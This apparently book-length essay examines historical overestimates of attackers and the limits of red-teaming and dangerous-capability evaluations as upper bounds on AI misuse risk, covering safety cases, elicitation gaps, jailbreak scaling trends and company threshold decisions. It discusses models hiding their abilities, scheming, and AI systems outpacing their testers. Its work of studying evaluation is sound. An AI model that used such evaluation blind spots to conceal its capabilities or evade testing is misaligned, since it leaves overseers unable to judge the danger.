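The forecasters who overestimated the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial made a common mistake. Defenders have also overestimated foreign armies, terrorists and hackers. Nobody seems to have counted how often, and, as with the broken ciphers, we can't estimate a rate from the famous cases. But these cases do show how intelligent people come to overestimate attackers.

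Defenders sometimes count an imagined attack as an ability. An untried idea is only a hypothesis, but after a few meetings it may be on the same list as attacks that somebody has carried out. Defenders may also judge that an attacker could probably manage each step of a plan, and conclude from this that the attacker could probably manage the whole plan. Or they may find no evidence of an attack and decide that the attacker must be hiding it.

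### Ten steps at 80 per cent

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

The plan fails about nine times in ten, although every step in it is likely to work. This result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of completing all ten steps |
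|---|---|
| One try at each step | 11% |
| Two independent tries at each step | 66% |
| Three independent tries at each step | 92% |
| One try, but the same skill decides every step | 80% |

Retries help only if a second try has a real chance of going differently. A group that lacks a skill will probably fail again for the same reason. In the last row, the group either has a competent engineer and completes every step, or has none and fails at the first. If nobody knows how the steps are related, the chance of completing them all could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent.

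The chance of at least one success also rises with the number of attackers. If twenty groups each have an independent 11 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is about 90 per cent.

This arithmetic can also make a real danger look negligible, because anyone can divide a plan into thirty steps and give each an 80 per cent chance of success. The right figure for each step is the chance of completing it given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. A group that has completed nine hard steps is probably skilled enough that its chance at the tenth is above 80 per cent.

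### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976 the CIA gave a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, twelve weeks to reassess Soviet strategic aims using the agency's own intelligence. According to the panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), the organisers deliberately picked people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

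Team B's treatment of submarines shows how analysts can take missing evidence as a sign of a threat. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy couldn't find them, and the official estimate was that the Soviets had little chance of learning how to within ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without using sound. It found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" difficult to understand, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

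The spending was a reason to suspect a system, but the failure to see one was not. Suppose the analysts thought, because of the spending, that there was a 20 per cent chance of a system, and that they would have had an even chance of noticing it. Having noticed nothing, they should have lowered their estimate to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} \approx 11\%$$

If the Soviets could have hidden the system perfectly, the estimate should have stayed at 20 per cent. It could have risen only if analysts were more likely to see signs of a system when there wasn't one than when there was.

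Team B had a better argument against the official estimate, which made a firm ten-year forecast about research that Americans didn't understand well. The official analysts had almost treated America's lack of progress as an upper bound on Soviet progress. Team B was surely right to be "certain that these probabilities are not zero", but we learn very little about a threat from knowing that its probability isn't zero.

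No evidence has since emerged that the Soviet navy could reliably track American missile submarines in the open ocean. Team B also expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had only about 235 that year.

Some still defend Team B. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet Union, particularly by exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American leaders. A red team can make the same mistake if it skips attacks that its own members would find pointless.

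The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* accepted some of Team B's criticisms but objected that the team's members came from only one segment of opinion. The report did not try to judge whose estimates were correct. Team B could have been right about the CIA's methods and still have produced less accurate estimates. The choice of members also made Team B's conclusions less informative, since a panel of pessimists would probably have reached a pessimistic conclusion even on much weaker evidence.

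### Aum Shinrikyo

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had also spent years trying to make biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) pieced together the cult's chemical and biological programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from interviews with former members in prison.

Aum Shinrikyo's resources would have made it look formidable. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh cites an estimate that it had $1.5 billion. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology and another senior member was a doctor, yet its biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody.

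According to Danzig and colleagues, a small group of leaders did most of the work themselves to protect the secret, which cut them off from people with the skills they lacked. The cult's hierarchy made the programme easy to start and fund, but put people in charge who were badly placed to judge it. Although the police were slow and lenient, their occasional investigations held the work back considerably.

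Bleek calls the cult's failure "over determined", because if it had solved the problem that probably stopped it, it would have run into several others. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to steer groups like his towards weapons that didn't work, but Bleek doubts that they were.

However, dismissing the cult would also have been a mistake, because its chemical programme also failed many times before it killed people. Danzig and colleagues therefore treat such failures as a warning that a persistent group may eventually succeed. CNAS (2011), the think tank that published the study, quotes a comparison with Russian roulette in which "some chambers are loaded". Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, puts more weight on the cult's failure despite its money, dedicated staff and strong motivation.

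They disagree about how much of the failure came from the difficulty of the task and how much from the cult's bungling, and a single case isn't enough to separate the two causes. Bleek thinks both mattered, and that later groups may be less inept.

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism (2019)* reports that after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures in the United States predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum's attacks, terrorists had still not carried out an attack on the scale these figures feared.

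### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

People have been forecasting crippling cyberattacks for even longer. The American defence secretary Leon Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, warned that attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He called the combined result a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and urged Congress to pass a security bill. Panetta could point to real attacks, including one that had wiped and ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, but that attack didn't show that attackers could derail trains.

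Three years later, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper (2015), told Congress in *Worldwide Cyber Threats* that the likelihood of a catastrophic attack from any particular actor was "remote at this time". He expected a long series of low-to-moderate attacks whose costs would add up. His forecast was the better one. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* counts 21 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998, with total inflation-adjusted losses of up to $310.4 billion, or nearly $15 billion each on average. These losses are large, but no single event paralysed a country. In a later War on the Rocks interview, a researcher who compares such losses with those from natural disasters said new data had made the gap "more lopsided".

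James Lewis's 2020 CSIS paper, *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, uses a stricter definition of catastrophe that requires casualties and destruction. By that standard, he wrote, no cyber catastrophe had ever occurred, though people had been predicting one since the mid-1990s. He argued that "it is easier to imagine a catastrophe than to produce it." For over a decade, forecasters had also said every year that terrorists and other non-state groups would have the most advanced abilities in two or three years. Lewis adds that someone who wrote one of the first warnings later admitted hoping to scare people into action, which makes that warning a poor estimate of what attackers could do.

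If every year carries the same independent risk, 25 years without a catastrophe put that risk below about 11 per cent a year, with 95 per cent confidence. That is enough to refute the view that a catastrophe was likely in any given year, but not an estimate of 3 per cent, since 25 years without one would then happen nearly half the time.

There are several possible explanations for why no such attack has happened. Lewis thinks that most attackers lack the skill and the few states that have it fear retaliation. Schneier (2018), in *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?*, quotes an article suggesting that terrorists may find cyberattacks undramatic and hard to claim credit for, or that "they just can't pull it off". The CyberWire's *Bye bye cyber Pearl Harbor* points to two decades of investment in defences. Panetta's speech may have contributed to that investment, and so helped prevent the attack he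 warned of, since Stone, in *How Leon Panetta’s ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ warning shaped Cyber Command*, credits it with shaping American strategy.

If attackers lacked the skill, Panetta overstated what they could do, but if capable states held back, he may have been wrong only about their intentions. Lewis believes that Russia and China could carry out damaging attacks but would gain nothing from them. The engineer Joe Weiss replies in Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020) that it is "imprudent to infer from peacetime precedents" what such attacks would do in a war. That is a good reason not to treat the peacetime record as an upper bound on what states could do, but it gives much less support to the repeated predictions that terrorists would soon catch up.

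### Dangerous text and dangerous people

Critics of claims about AI risk make a similar argument about tests in which a model only has to write something. The strongest version is that such a test covers one step of a long project, often the one easiest to put into words. The attacker still needs materials, money, practice, secrecy and colleagues who can work together. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticizes red-team reports for roughly this reason.

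Aum is good evidence for the critics, because it had educated staff and plenty of money and still failed. Like the critics, Bleek concluded that successful bioterrorism is "more challenging than it is often portrayed", though he was not writing about AI. The critics can also cite Active Site's trial, in which novices with AI models did no better than the control group at the central tasks.

Suppose nine steps of a project each have an 80 per cent chance of success, and the tenth, which depends on expert advice, has a 40 per cent chance. The whole project succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If a model's perfect advice makes the tenth step certain, the project still succeeds only 13 per cent of the time. The critics are therefore right that a test of the advice alone, on which the model would score perfectly, would greatly exaggerate the attacker's chances. But the model still makes success two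 and a half times as likely, and for a disaster that could kill thousands of people, that increase matters even if most attempts fail.

The usual reply to the historical evidence is that past attackers' failures don't show that more capable attackers would fail. This reply is strongest for hacking. Lewis doubted most attackers in 2020 mainly because they lacked skill and experience, and the results on Zero Energy suggest that a model can now supply much of both. The models had to carry out the attack on that network themselves, so the complaint about text doesn't apply there.

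In biology the reply is more speculative. Aum's leaders had to choose between secrecy and expertise. A group that could ask a model its questions might face less of a tradeoff, unless the company running the model noticed. But a model can't make a leader take good advice, and people would still have to do the physical work.

Someone could also use this reply to explain away any number of quiet years, so people who rely on it should say in advance what would change their minds. A reasonable candidate would be a large trial in which novices using the newest models still did no better than the control group.

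### What overestimates cost

People often defend a high estimate of attackers' abilities by saying it is safer to assume the worst. This works well when extra protection is easy to add, such as a slightly longer cipher key. Otherwise, it gives planners no way to decide when to stop adding protection, because somebody can always imagine a worse attack.

Thinking only about the worst case also leaves out probability, which the planner needs to divide a budget. Suppose a catastrophic attack would cost $100 billion and ordinary break-ins cost an average of $250 million a year. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, its average cost is $10 million a year, and the break-ins deserve most of the money. If the chance is 1 in 100, the average is $1 billion a year, and the catastrophe deserves more. A planner who considered only the worst case would divide the budget the same way both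 times. Averages are a poor guide to disasters that nobody could recover from, but the planner still needs some way to compare those disasters with one another.

The most obvious cost of overstating what attackers could do is money spent on the wrong threat. CSIS's *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity* recommends ignoring proposals aimed at "imaginary catastrophes" or giving them low priority. Meanwhile, as Clapper reported in 2015, intruders had stolen 21.5 million records from the US government's personnel office. The American Conservative argues that doomsday rhetoric distorts people's understanding of threats like this one.

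Researchers also suffer when safeguards block their work. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, ten of them from people planning harm. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others will stop nine dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if any of the nine could have led to a disaster. If the developer has overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the filter still blocks just as many harmless questions, but provides only a hundredth of the benefit the developer expected.

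Repeated false alarms also make later warnings less believable. Lewis thinks scaring people may have been a reasonable strategy in the 1990s but no longer is. An official who has heard for 25 years that terrorists are about to acquire these abilities has good reason to doubt the next warning, even if AI models have since made it true.

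## Can a test attacker be made strong enough to give an upper bound?

To decide that a model is safe to release, someone has to show that attackers could do at most a tolerable amount of harm with it. Neither a list of successful attacks nor a history of warnings that didn't come true can show this.

Engineers in other industries set out such a conclusion in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. For AI, the simplest version is an inability argument, in which, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer argues that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The paper sketches one only as an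 illustration and doesn't claim that such an argument would be sound.

### The argument from a stronger stand-in

Suppose the owner of the network with 100 machines hires better hackers than any criminal who is likely to attack it. The owner also gives them a staff account, which a criminal would have to steal first. The team captures nothing, and the owner reasons as follows:

1. The team can do everything a criminal could do.
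2. The team's task was easier than a criminal's, and no criminal can avoid it.
3. The team did its best and failed.
4. Therefore a criminal would fail too.

This is the argument from subsets in reverse. Let $A$ be the attacks open to the criminal and $T$ the attacks open to the team. If $A$ lies inside $T$, then

$$\max_{a \in A} v(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in T} v(a)$$

and the team's best result is an upper bound, provided the team really found its best attack. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls a stand-in of this kind a "bounding adversary", meaning one at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces.

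A test team that is better overall than the attackers it stands in for can still miss flaws they would find, so being better overall isn't enough to give an upper bound. For example, an owner who had used the AI agent ARTEMIS as a stand-in for lower-scoring human hackers would have missed a serious flaw that eight of ten professionals found.

The claim about the task fails if there is a way to do harm without it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds this weakness in an argument that a model is unable to scheme, or secretly pursue aims of its own. The argument's premise is that scheming can't cause harm unless the model understands its situation and can act stealthily, but it doesn't prove that every path to harm requires both. The full safety case that the paper examines, for a company called RobotCorp, makes up for this with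 a breakdown of the possible paths and some added controls. Hacking tests can have the same weakness, since a model that fails to find software flaws may still get in with an exposed password.

The task can also be too hard. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses someone's password by looking at them. Success would be frightening, but failure shows almost nothing. While working on dangerous-capability evaluations with a team at Anthropic, Duvenaud found that many tasks were either trivial or impossible depending on the set-up. For example, misleading a trusting novice may be easy and misleading an expert very hard, and the team didn't know which a real attack would require.

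Even if the task is right, a model that fails in a limited number of attempts might still succeed occasionally, or it might be hiding its ability.

### Better testers, weaker safeguards and easier tasks

Testers can get an advantage over real attackers by using a version of the model without safeguards. When OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with o3, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests as a stand-in for the most an adversary could get from o3 with jailbreaks. This assumes that a jailbreak never makes a model more capable than it would be without refusals. That seems reasonable, because jailbreaks often make answers worse. Riegler and colleagues cite a study in which jailbreaks cut accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92 per cent.

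Training the model for the dangerous task can make a test attacker stronger still. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology training data, so their result is more useful as an upper bound on what novices could gain. It is much less useful as a bound for a government laboratory, which may have better data than OpenAI.

Testers can also make the task easier. The five simulated networks on which gpt-oss scored zero without hints were simpler than real company networks, and Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve them all. They treat a poor result there as a strong sign that a model lacks the skills to carry out attacks by itself. It is weaker evidence about what a skilled person could do by using the model for a few steps and doing the rest by hand.

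Another option is to build an attacker that is better than the available human attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, and reports that it succeeded more often on average than any existing method, "substantially outperforming human red-teamers". The model is a promising stand-in for human attackers, but it could still miss attacks that they find, despite its higher average. An adversary with enough computing power could also train its own attacker.

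### Extrapolating to stronger attackers

If no available attacker is as strong as the adversary, a developer can test with several attackers of different strengths and extrapolate the trend to the adversary's strength. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They measured each model's strength by its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts got a harmful answer.

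They converted each score $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and subtracted the target's figure from the attacker's to get a capability gap $\delta$. For the median target, the success rate $q$ follows

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

For a target that scores 80 per cent on MMLU-Pro, the formula gives:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 60% | 8% |
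| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 95% | 87% |

A developer who had tested only with attackers scoring up to 60 per cent would have seen 8 per cent of attacks succeed. The formula predicts that a much stronger attacker would succeed most of the time, which is a far better estimate than assuming the rate will stay the same.

It is still a forecast, not an upper bound. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62 per cent, so the figures from 70 per cent upwards go beyond any attacker tested. They also depend on general ability being a good measure of attacking skill. Panfilov and colleagues warn that a weak model trained specifically to attack might do far better than its score predicts, and GPT-Red shows how much such training can achieve. New attack methods can also shift the whole curve. Stronger methods kept working across larger capability gaps, and the researchers tested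 only four methods. In the other direction, four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of Meta's safety training.

The researchers also used the formula to forecast how well human testers will do, assuming a person scores 89.8 per cent. In this forecast, people succeed less and less often as models pass that score. A human team's failure against such a model would then be weak evidence of what another advanced model could do to it.

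### A cyber inability argument

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out a full inability argument for hacking so that developers could add their own evidence. The researchers were from GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. In their example, the developer has to show that a model can't raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.

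| What the developer claims | Main evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of AI-enabled attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring and an emergency plan | Harm comes before the developer can react |
| The developer has identified the easiest ways to do harm with known kinds of attack | Published research and expert advice | Governments keep some methods secret |
| The test tasks represent those ways well | Expert advice and trials with people | Commercial pressure leads testers to pick tasks the model does badly |
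| The model scores below the danger threshold | Test results and independent review | Other people have better ways of using the model |

Testing easy ways to do harm keeps the work manageable. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model that can't help with the least demanding attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This argument holds only if the same tasks are easy for people and for models. GPT-5.6 Sol's uneven results on Irregular's challenges suggest that a developer shouldn't assume this.

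The claim about new kinds of attack is the weakest because it isn't based on a test. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. They propose that the developer watch for such attacks after release and take the model offline if one appears, but note that companies have strong reasons not to shut down a product. The upper bound therefore depends on a company's future behaviour as well as on the model's abilities.

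Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put probabilities on this part of the template. The developer claims that it could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and this depends on three smaller claims. For illustration, they gave these probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is

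$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 43\%$$

before allowing for any mistake in the reasoning that connects them. This small fragment of the argument has seven parts altogether. To be 95 per cent confident in its conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each part. A full safety case has many more parts.

Having more than one independent argument for the same claim would help. If two such arguments each had an 80 per cent chance of being sound, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one was. But two arguments that rely on the same red team aren't independent.

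Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert, how likely each of the template's objections was to hold. The estimates ranged from 19 per cent, for the objection that models might scheme and get past further training, to 73 per cent, for the objection that attackers' private data would undermine the tests. These figures are weak evidence, because copies of one small model are likely to share the same mistakes, but the ranking is at least a reasonable guide to which objections to check first.

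Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold cautiously, so that an attacker with secret methods or better data could get somewhat more out of the model without reaching a dangerous level. They don't say how large this safety margin should be.

The template can no longer support releasing a leading model without safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, so OpenAI can't argue that the model lacks the ability to hack. The company has to argue instead that safeguards will stop people from using that ability, which Goemans and colleagues class as a control argument. An inability argument could still work for a smaller model or a different danger.

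### How a safety margin runs out

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of dangerous-capability testing that helps show how large a margin needs to be. They place danger on a single scale. A model's true level is $y$, and the testers' estimate $\hat y$ is the highest level that any test detected. The tests have a sensitivity $r(u)$ at each level $u$, which is higher where the testers have more or better tests. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level $x$ is

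$$P(\hat y \le x) = \exp\left(-\int_x^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The estimate is a lower bound by design, because the researchers assume that tests never raise false alarms. It is therefore too low on average, by an amount they call its bias. If the sensitivity is a constant $k$, the bias settles at about $1/k$ levels, and the chance of missing the top $m$ levels of danger is $e^{-km}$.

Suppose a developer will act if a test finds danger at level 5, and disaster becomes possible at level 7. The margin is two levels. The formula gives:

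| Sensitivity $k$ | Average shortfall | Chance that a level-7 model tests below 5 | Margin needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 levels | 37% | 6 levels |
| 1 | 1 level | 14% | 3 levels |
| 2 | 0.5 levels | 2% | 1.5 levels |

The margin has to be about three times the average shortfall to reduce the developer's risk of missing the danger to 5 per cent. With a margin equal to the average shortfall, the developer would still miss it 37 per cent of the time.

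Delay also uses up the margin. If models advance by one level between tests and another half a level while managers decide how to respond, only half a level of a two-level margin is left to cover what the tests missed. With a sensitivity of 1, the chance of missing the danger is then about 61 per cent.

The margin also helps little if testers have few tests for the levels it covers. In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and the tests are equally sensitive throughout. The chance that testers never notice that models have crossed the threshold is just under 0.1. When testers notice, models are on average 1.5 levels past it. If sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, the chance of never noticing rises to 0.4. If the threshold itself lies where the tests are less sensitive, the chance rises above 0.8.

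Competition can produce this pattern. Companies racing to release models may pay for good tests at first and then spend less on tests for more serious dangers. In the researchers' simulation, the bias shrinks for a while, which makes the tests look increasingly good, and then grows quickly just past the threshold.

The model leaves out a lot, including false alarms and the fact that real dangers don't lie on one scale. The true sensitivity is also unknown. Bova and colleagues looked at published tests by METR and by Apollo Research, which studies scheming, and concluded that sensitivity would be hard to work out from them. Testers could perhaps estimate it using positive controls at several levels of danger. Until they do, developers can use the model to see why a margin might fail, but not to decide what margin to use.

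### Do decisions need an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that better testing of the current kind can't produce an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. In one test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded 5 per cent of the time. With a new scaffold, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 100 per cent of the time when allowed repeated attempts. An upper bound based on the first result would have been far too low, even with a generous margin added.

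A company worried about human attackers needs to bound only what those attackers could get out of the model, not everything the model could do. If the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, the testers' failure to find any can be good evidence that the attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current tests fall well short.

The usual reply is that a developer deciding whether to release a model needs only a low enough probability that it is dangerous. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model is $L$ times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, the developer should release the model when the odds that it is dangerous are at most $1/L$.

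If a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous (odds of 1 to 4) and $L$ is 100, the odds must fall by a factor of 25. The good red team described earlier, which succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, cuts the odds by a factor of nine each time it fails. Two independent failures would be enough, without any proof that the model can't be dangerous.

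But the 90 per cent has to be the share of models dangerous in the real adversary's hands that the testers would catch. If the adversary is stronger than the testers, some models will be dangerous only when used by people who know something the testers don't. Suppose the team would catch half of the models that the adversary could misuse. Each failure then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 1.8, and the developer needs six independent failures instead of two.

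More testing may stop helping at some point. If one in twenty dangerous models is dangerous only through a method that no available tester knows, then failed campaigns, however many there are, can cut the odds by at most a factor of twenty, from 1 in 4 to 1 in 80. That doesn't meet the developer's standard of 1 in 100. Kaur is right that a developer can make a sensible decision without a strict upper bound, but Barnett and Thiergart's objection still applies to the one-in-twenty figure, because testers can't measure how often they would miss a method they don't know.

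### Fixed systems and limited adversaries

An inability argument is most convincing when a company runs the model on its own computers and worries mainly about amateurs. Its testers can use versions without safeguards and train them further, which amateurs can't do. The company also controls part of the software around the model, and can retest the model when someone publishes a better way of using it. If expert testers with these advantages still can't get the model to give dangerous help, an amateur probably can't either.

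The argument covers only the system the testers tried. Riegler and colleagues gave a very small model a target with nine planted software flaws. The system found all nine with a full set of hand-built tools, but the same model confirmed none without them. Most of the ability lay in the tools, so a test of the model alone would have given no useful upper bound on what somebody could do with the whole system. This is one reason safety engineers keep a safety case up to date for as long as a system is in use.

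A developer that releases a model's weights (its parameters) loses most of these advantages, because attackers can then do nearly everything the testers can. The developer can't withdraw the model if an attack succeeds, so Goemans and colleagues say a safety case for an open model needs more foresight. The upper bound has to cover improvements that nobody has made yet. A thief who steals a model's weights can do the same things, and Barnett and Thiergart report that experts think determined governments could already steal them.

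Governments are difficult adversaries to bound because outsiders don't know what they can do. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this matters less while a model is no better than a government's own experts, who could do the work without it. It matters more once a model can automate attacks cheaply on a large scale, even if an expert could have carried out each one.

The argument is weakest when the adversary is the AI system itself and is more capable than its testers. Further training can bring out an ability that people know how to demonstrate, such as exploiting a familiar kind of software flaw. It may not bring out an ability to find kinds of flaws that no human has discovered, because nobody has examples to train on. The system might still use that ability when acting on its own, and the testers would have no test attacker that could reveal it.

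## What do regulators and AI companies infer from such tests?

AI companies can't wait for an upper bound before deciding whether to release a model, so many use thresholds. They choose a level of ability in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for each main kind of danger. In biology, a model has "High" ability if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model, and during development if the model reaches "Critical" ability.

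A lower bound from a sound test can prove that a model has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is 60 and the model scores 65, the model has crossed it. A score of 40 alone doesn't show whether it has, because better testers might have got 65 out of the same model.

### Two burdens of proof

Let $m$ be the test result, $L$ the line, and $g$ the largest shortfall the company thinks its testers could plausibly have left. A company that acts only when a test has shown danger adds safeguards if $m \ge L$. A company that acts unless it can rule danger out adds them if

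$$m + g \ge L$$

With the line at 60 and $g$ at 20, the two rules give:

| Test result | Act when danger is shown | Act unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 45 | No new safeguards | Safeguards |
| 65 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The first rule treats a lower bound as if it were the true level. The second allows for the elicitation gap, but somebody has to choose $g$. A lower bound alone puts no limit on $g$, so a company that refused to judge how large $g$ could be would have to add safeguards to every model.

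### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the second rule. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. The threshold in this case was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

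Part of the evidence was an uplift trial described in Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
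| Internet only | 25% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to rule the danger out. That was sensible, because the control group's average of 25 per cent had a margin of 13 points either way, and an average of 22.5 per cent would have raised Opus 4's ratio to 2.8. An average of 15 per cent, also within the margin, would have raised Sonnet 4's ratio to 2.8, yet Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger protections.

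The trial could not have shown danger by Anthropic's standard. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of only 4, below Anthropic's upper threshold. The alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, presumably a difference of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible difference was 75. A company that waited for this trial to show danger before adding safeguards would have added none, however good the plans were.

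Anthropic also used two long virology tests. It treated scores below 50 per cent as ruling the danger out, scores above 80 per cent as showing it, and anything between as a reason for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 per cent. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 64 per cent, and Anthropic noted that it remained below the upper threshold. But both scores were in the middle range, so the tests had neither shown the danger nor ruled it out. Anthropic seems to have required less reassurance about Sonnet 4 than about Opus 4.

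The results may also have mattered less to the decision than they seem to. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to protect its next most advanced model more strongly, whether or not it had found this necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to improve the protections through use. These included filters that check exchanges with the model in real time. Precaution was much easier because Anthropic could still sell the model and had said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

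Once Anthropic accepted the stronger protections, it had to rule out the need for the next set, meant for models that could help experts. Part of its evidence was a very small search, in which one expert talked with the model over two days and found it unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree.

### "Cannot rule out" at OpenAI

OpenAI made a similar judgement about hacking a year later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, it said that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. SC Media reports that OpenAI had already decided to treat all its future models as though they could reach High ability in hacking, the lower threshold, without waiting for test results.

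Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August it paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it extended its monitoring for risky actions. Perhaps that was enough, and OpenAI may by then have worked out which safeguards a Critical model needed. But a "cannot rule out" finding protects people only as much as the response to it does, and a company that chooses its response after the finding has a lot of freedom.

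### What the EU asks of testers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its lead drafters say they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, in a statement published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

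The code defines elicitation by its purpose of measuring the full range of abilities people "can likely" get from a model. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods and minimise the risk that a model hides what it can do. At a minimum, their testers must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to each risk scenario. They must also match the tools and software people will probably use with the model.

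An upper bound requires this comparison. But each company writes its own risk scenarios, so a company that considers only amateurs doesn't have to match anyone more skilled. If its scenarios include foreign governments, it has to match people whose methods it doesn't know.

The code also roughly describes a serious attacker, but for the purpose of protecting models from theft rather than testing them. This attacker is comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing a model in most cases. Testers get some advantages, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity. Whether these make up for the attacker's extra months probably depends on the danger being tested for.

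A company may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so the burden of proof is on the company. It must add a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, improvements after the test and how accurate similar assessments have been. The code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

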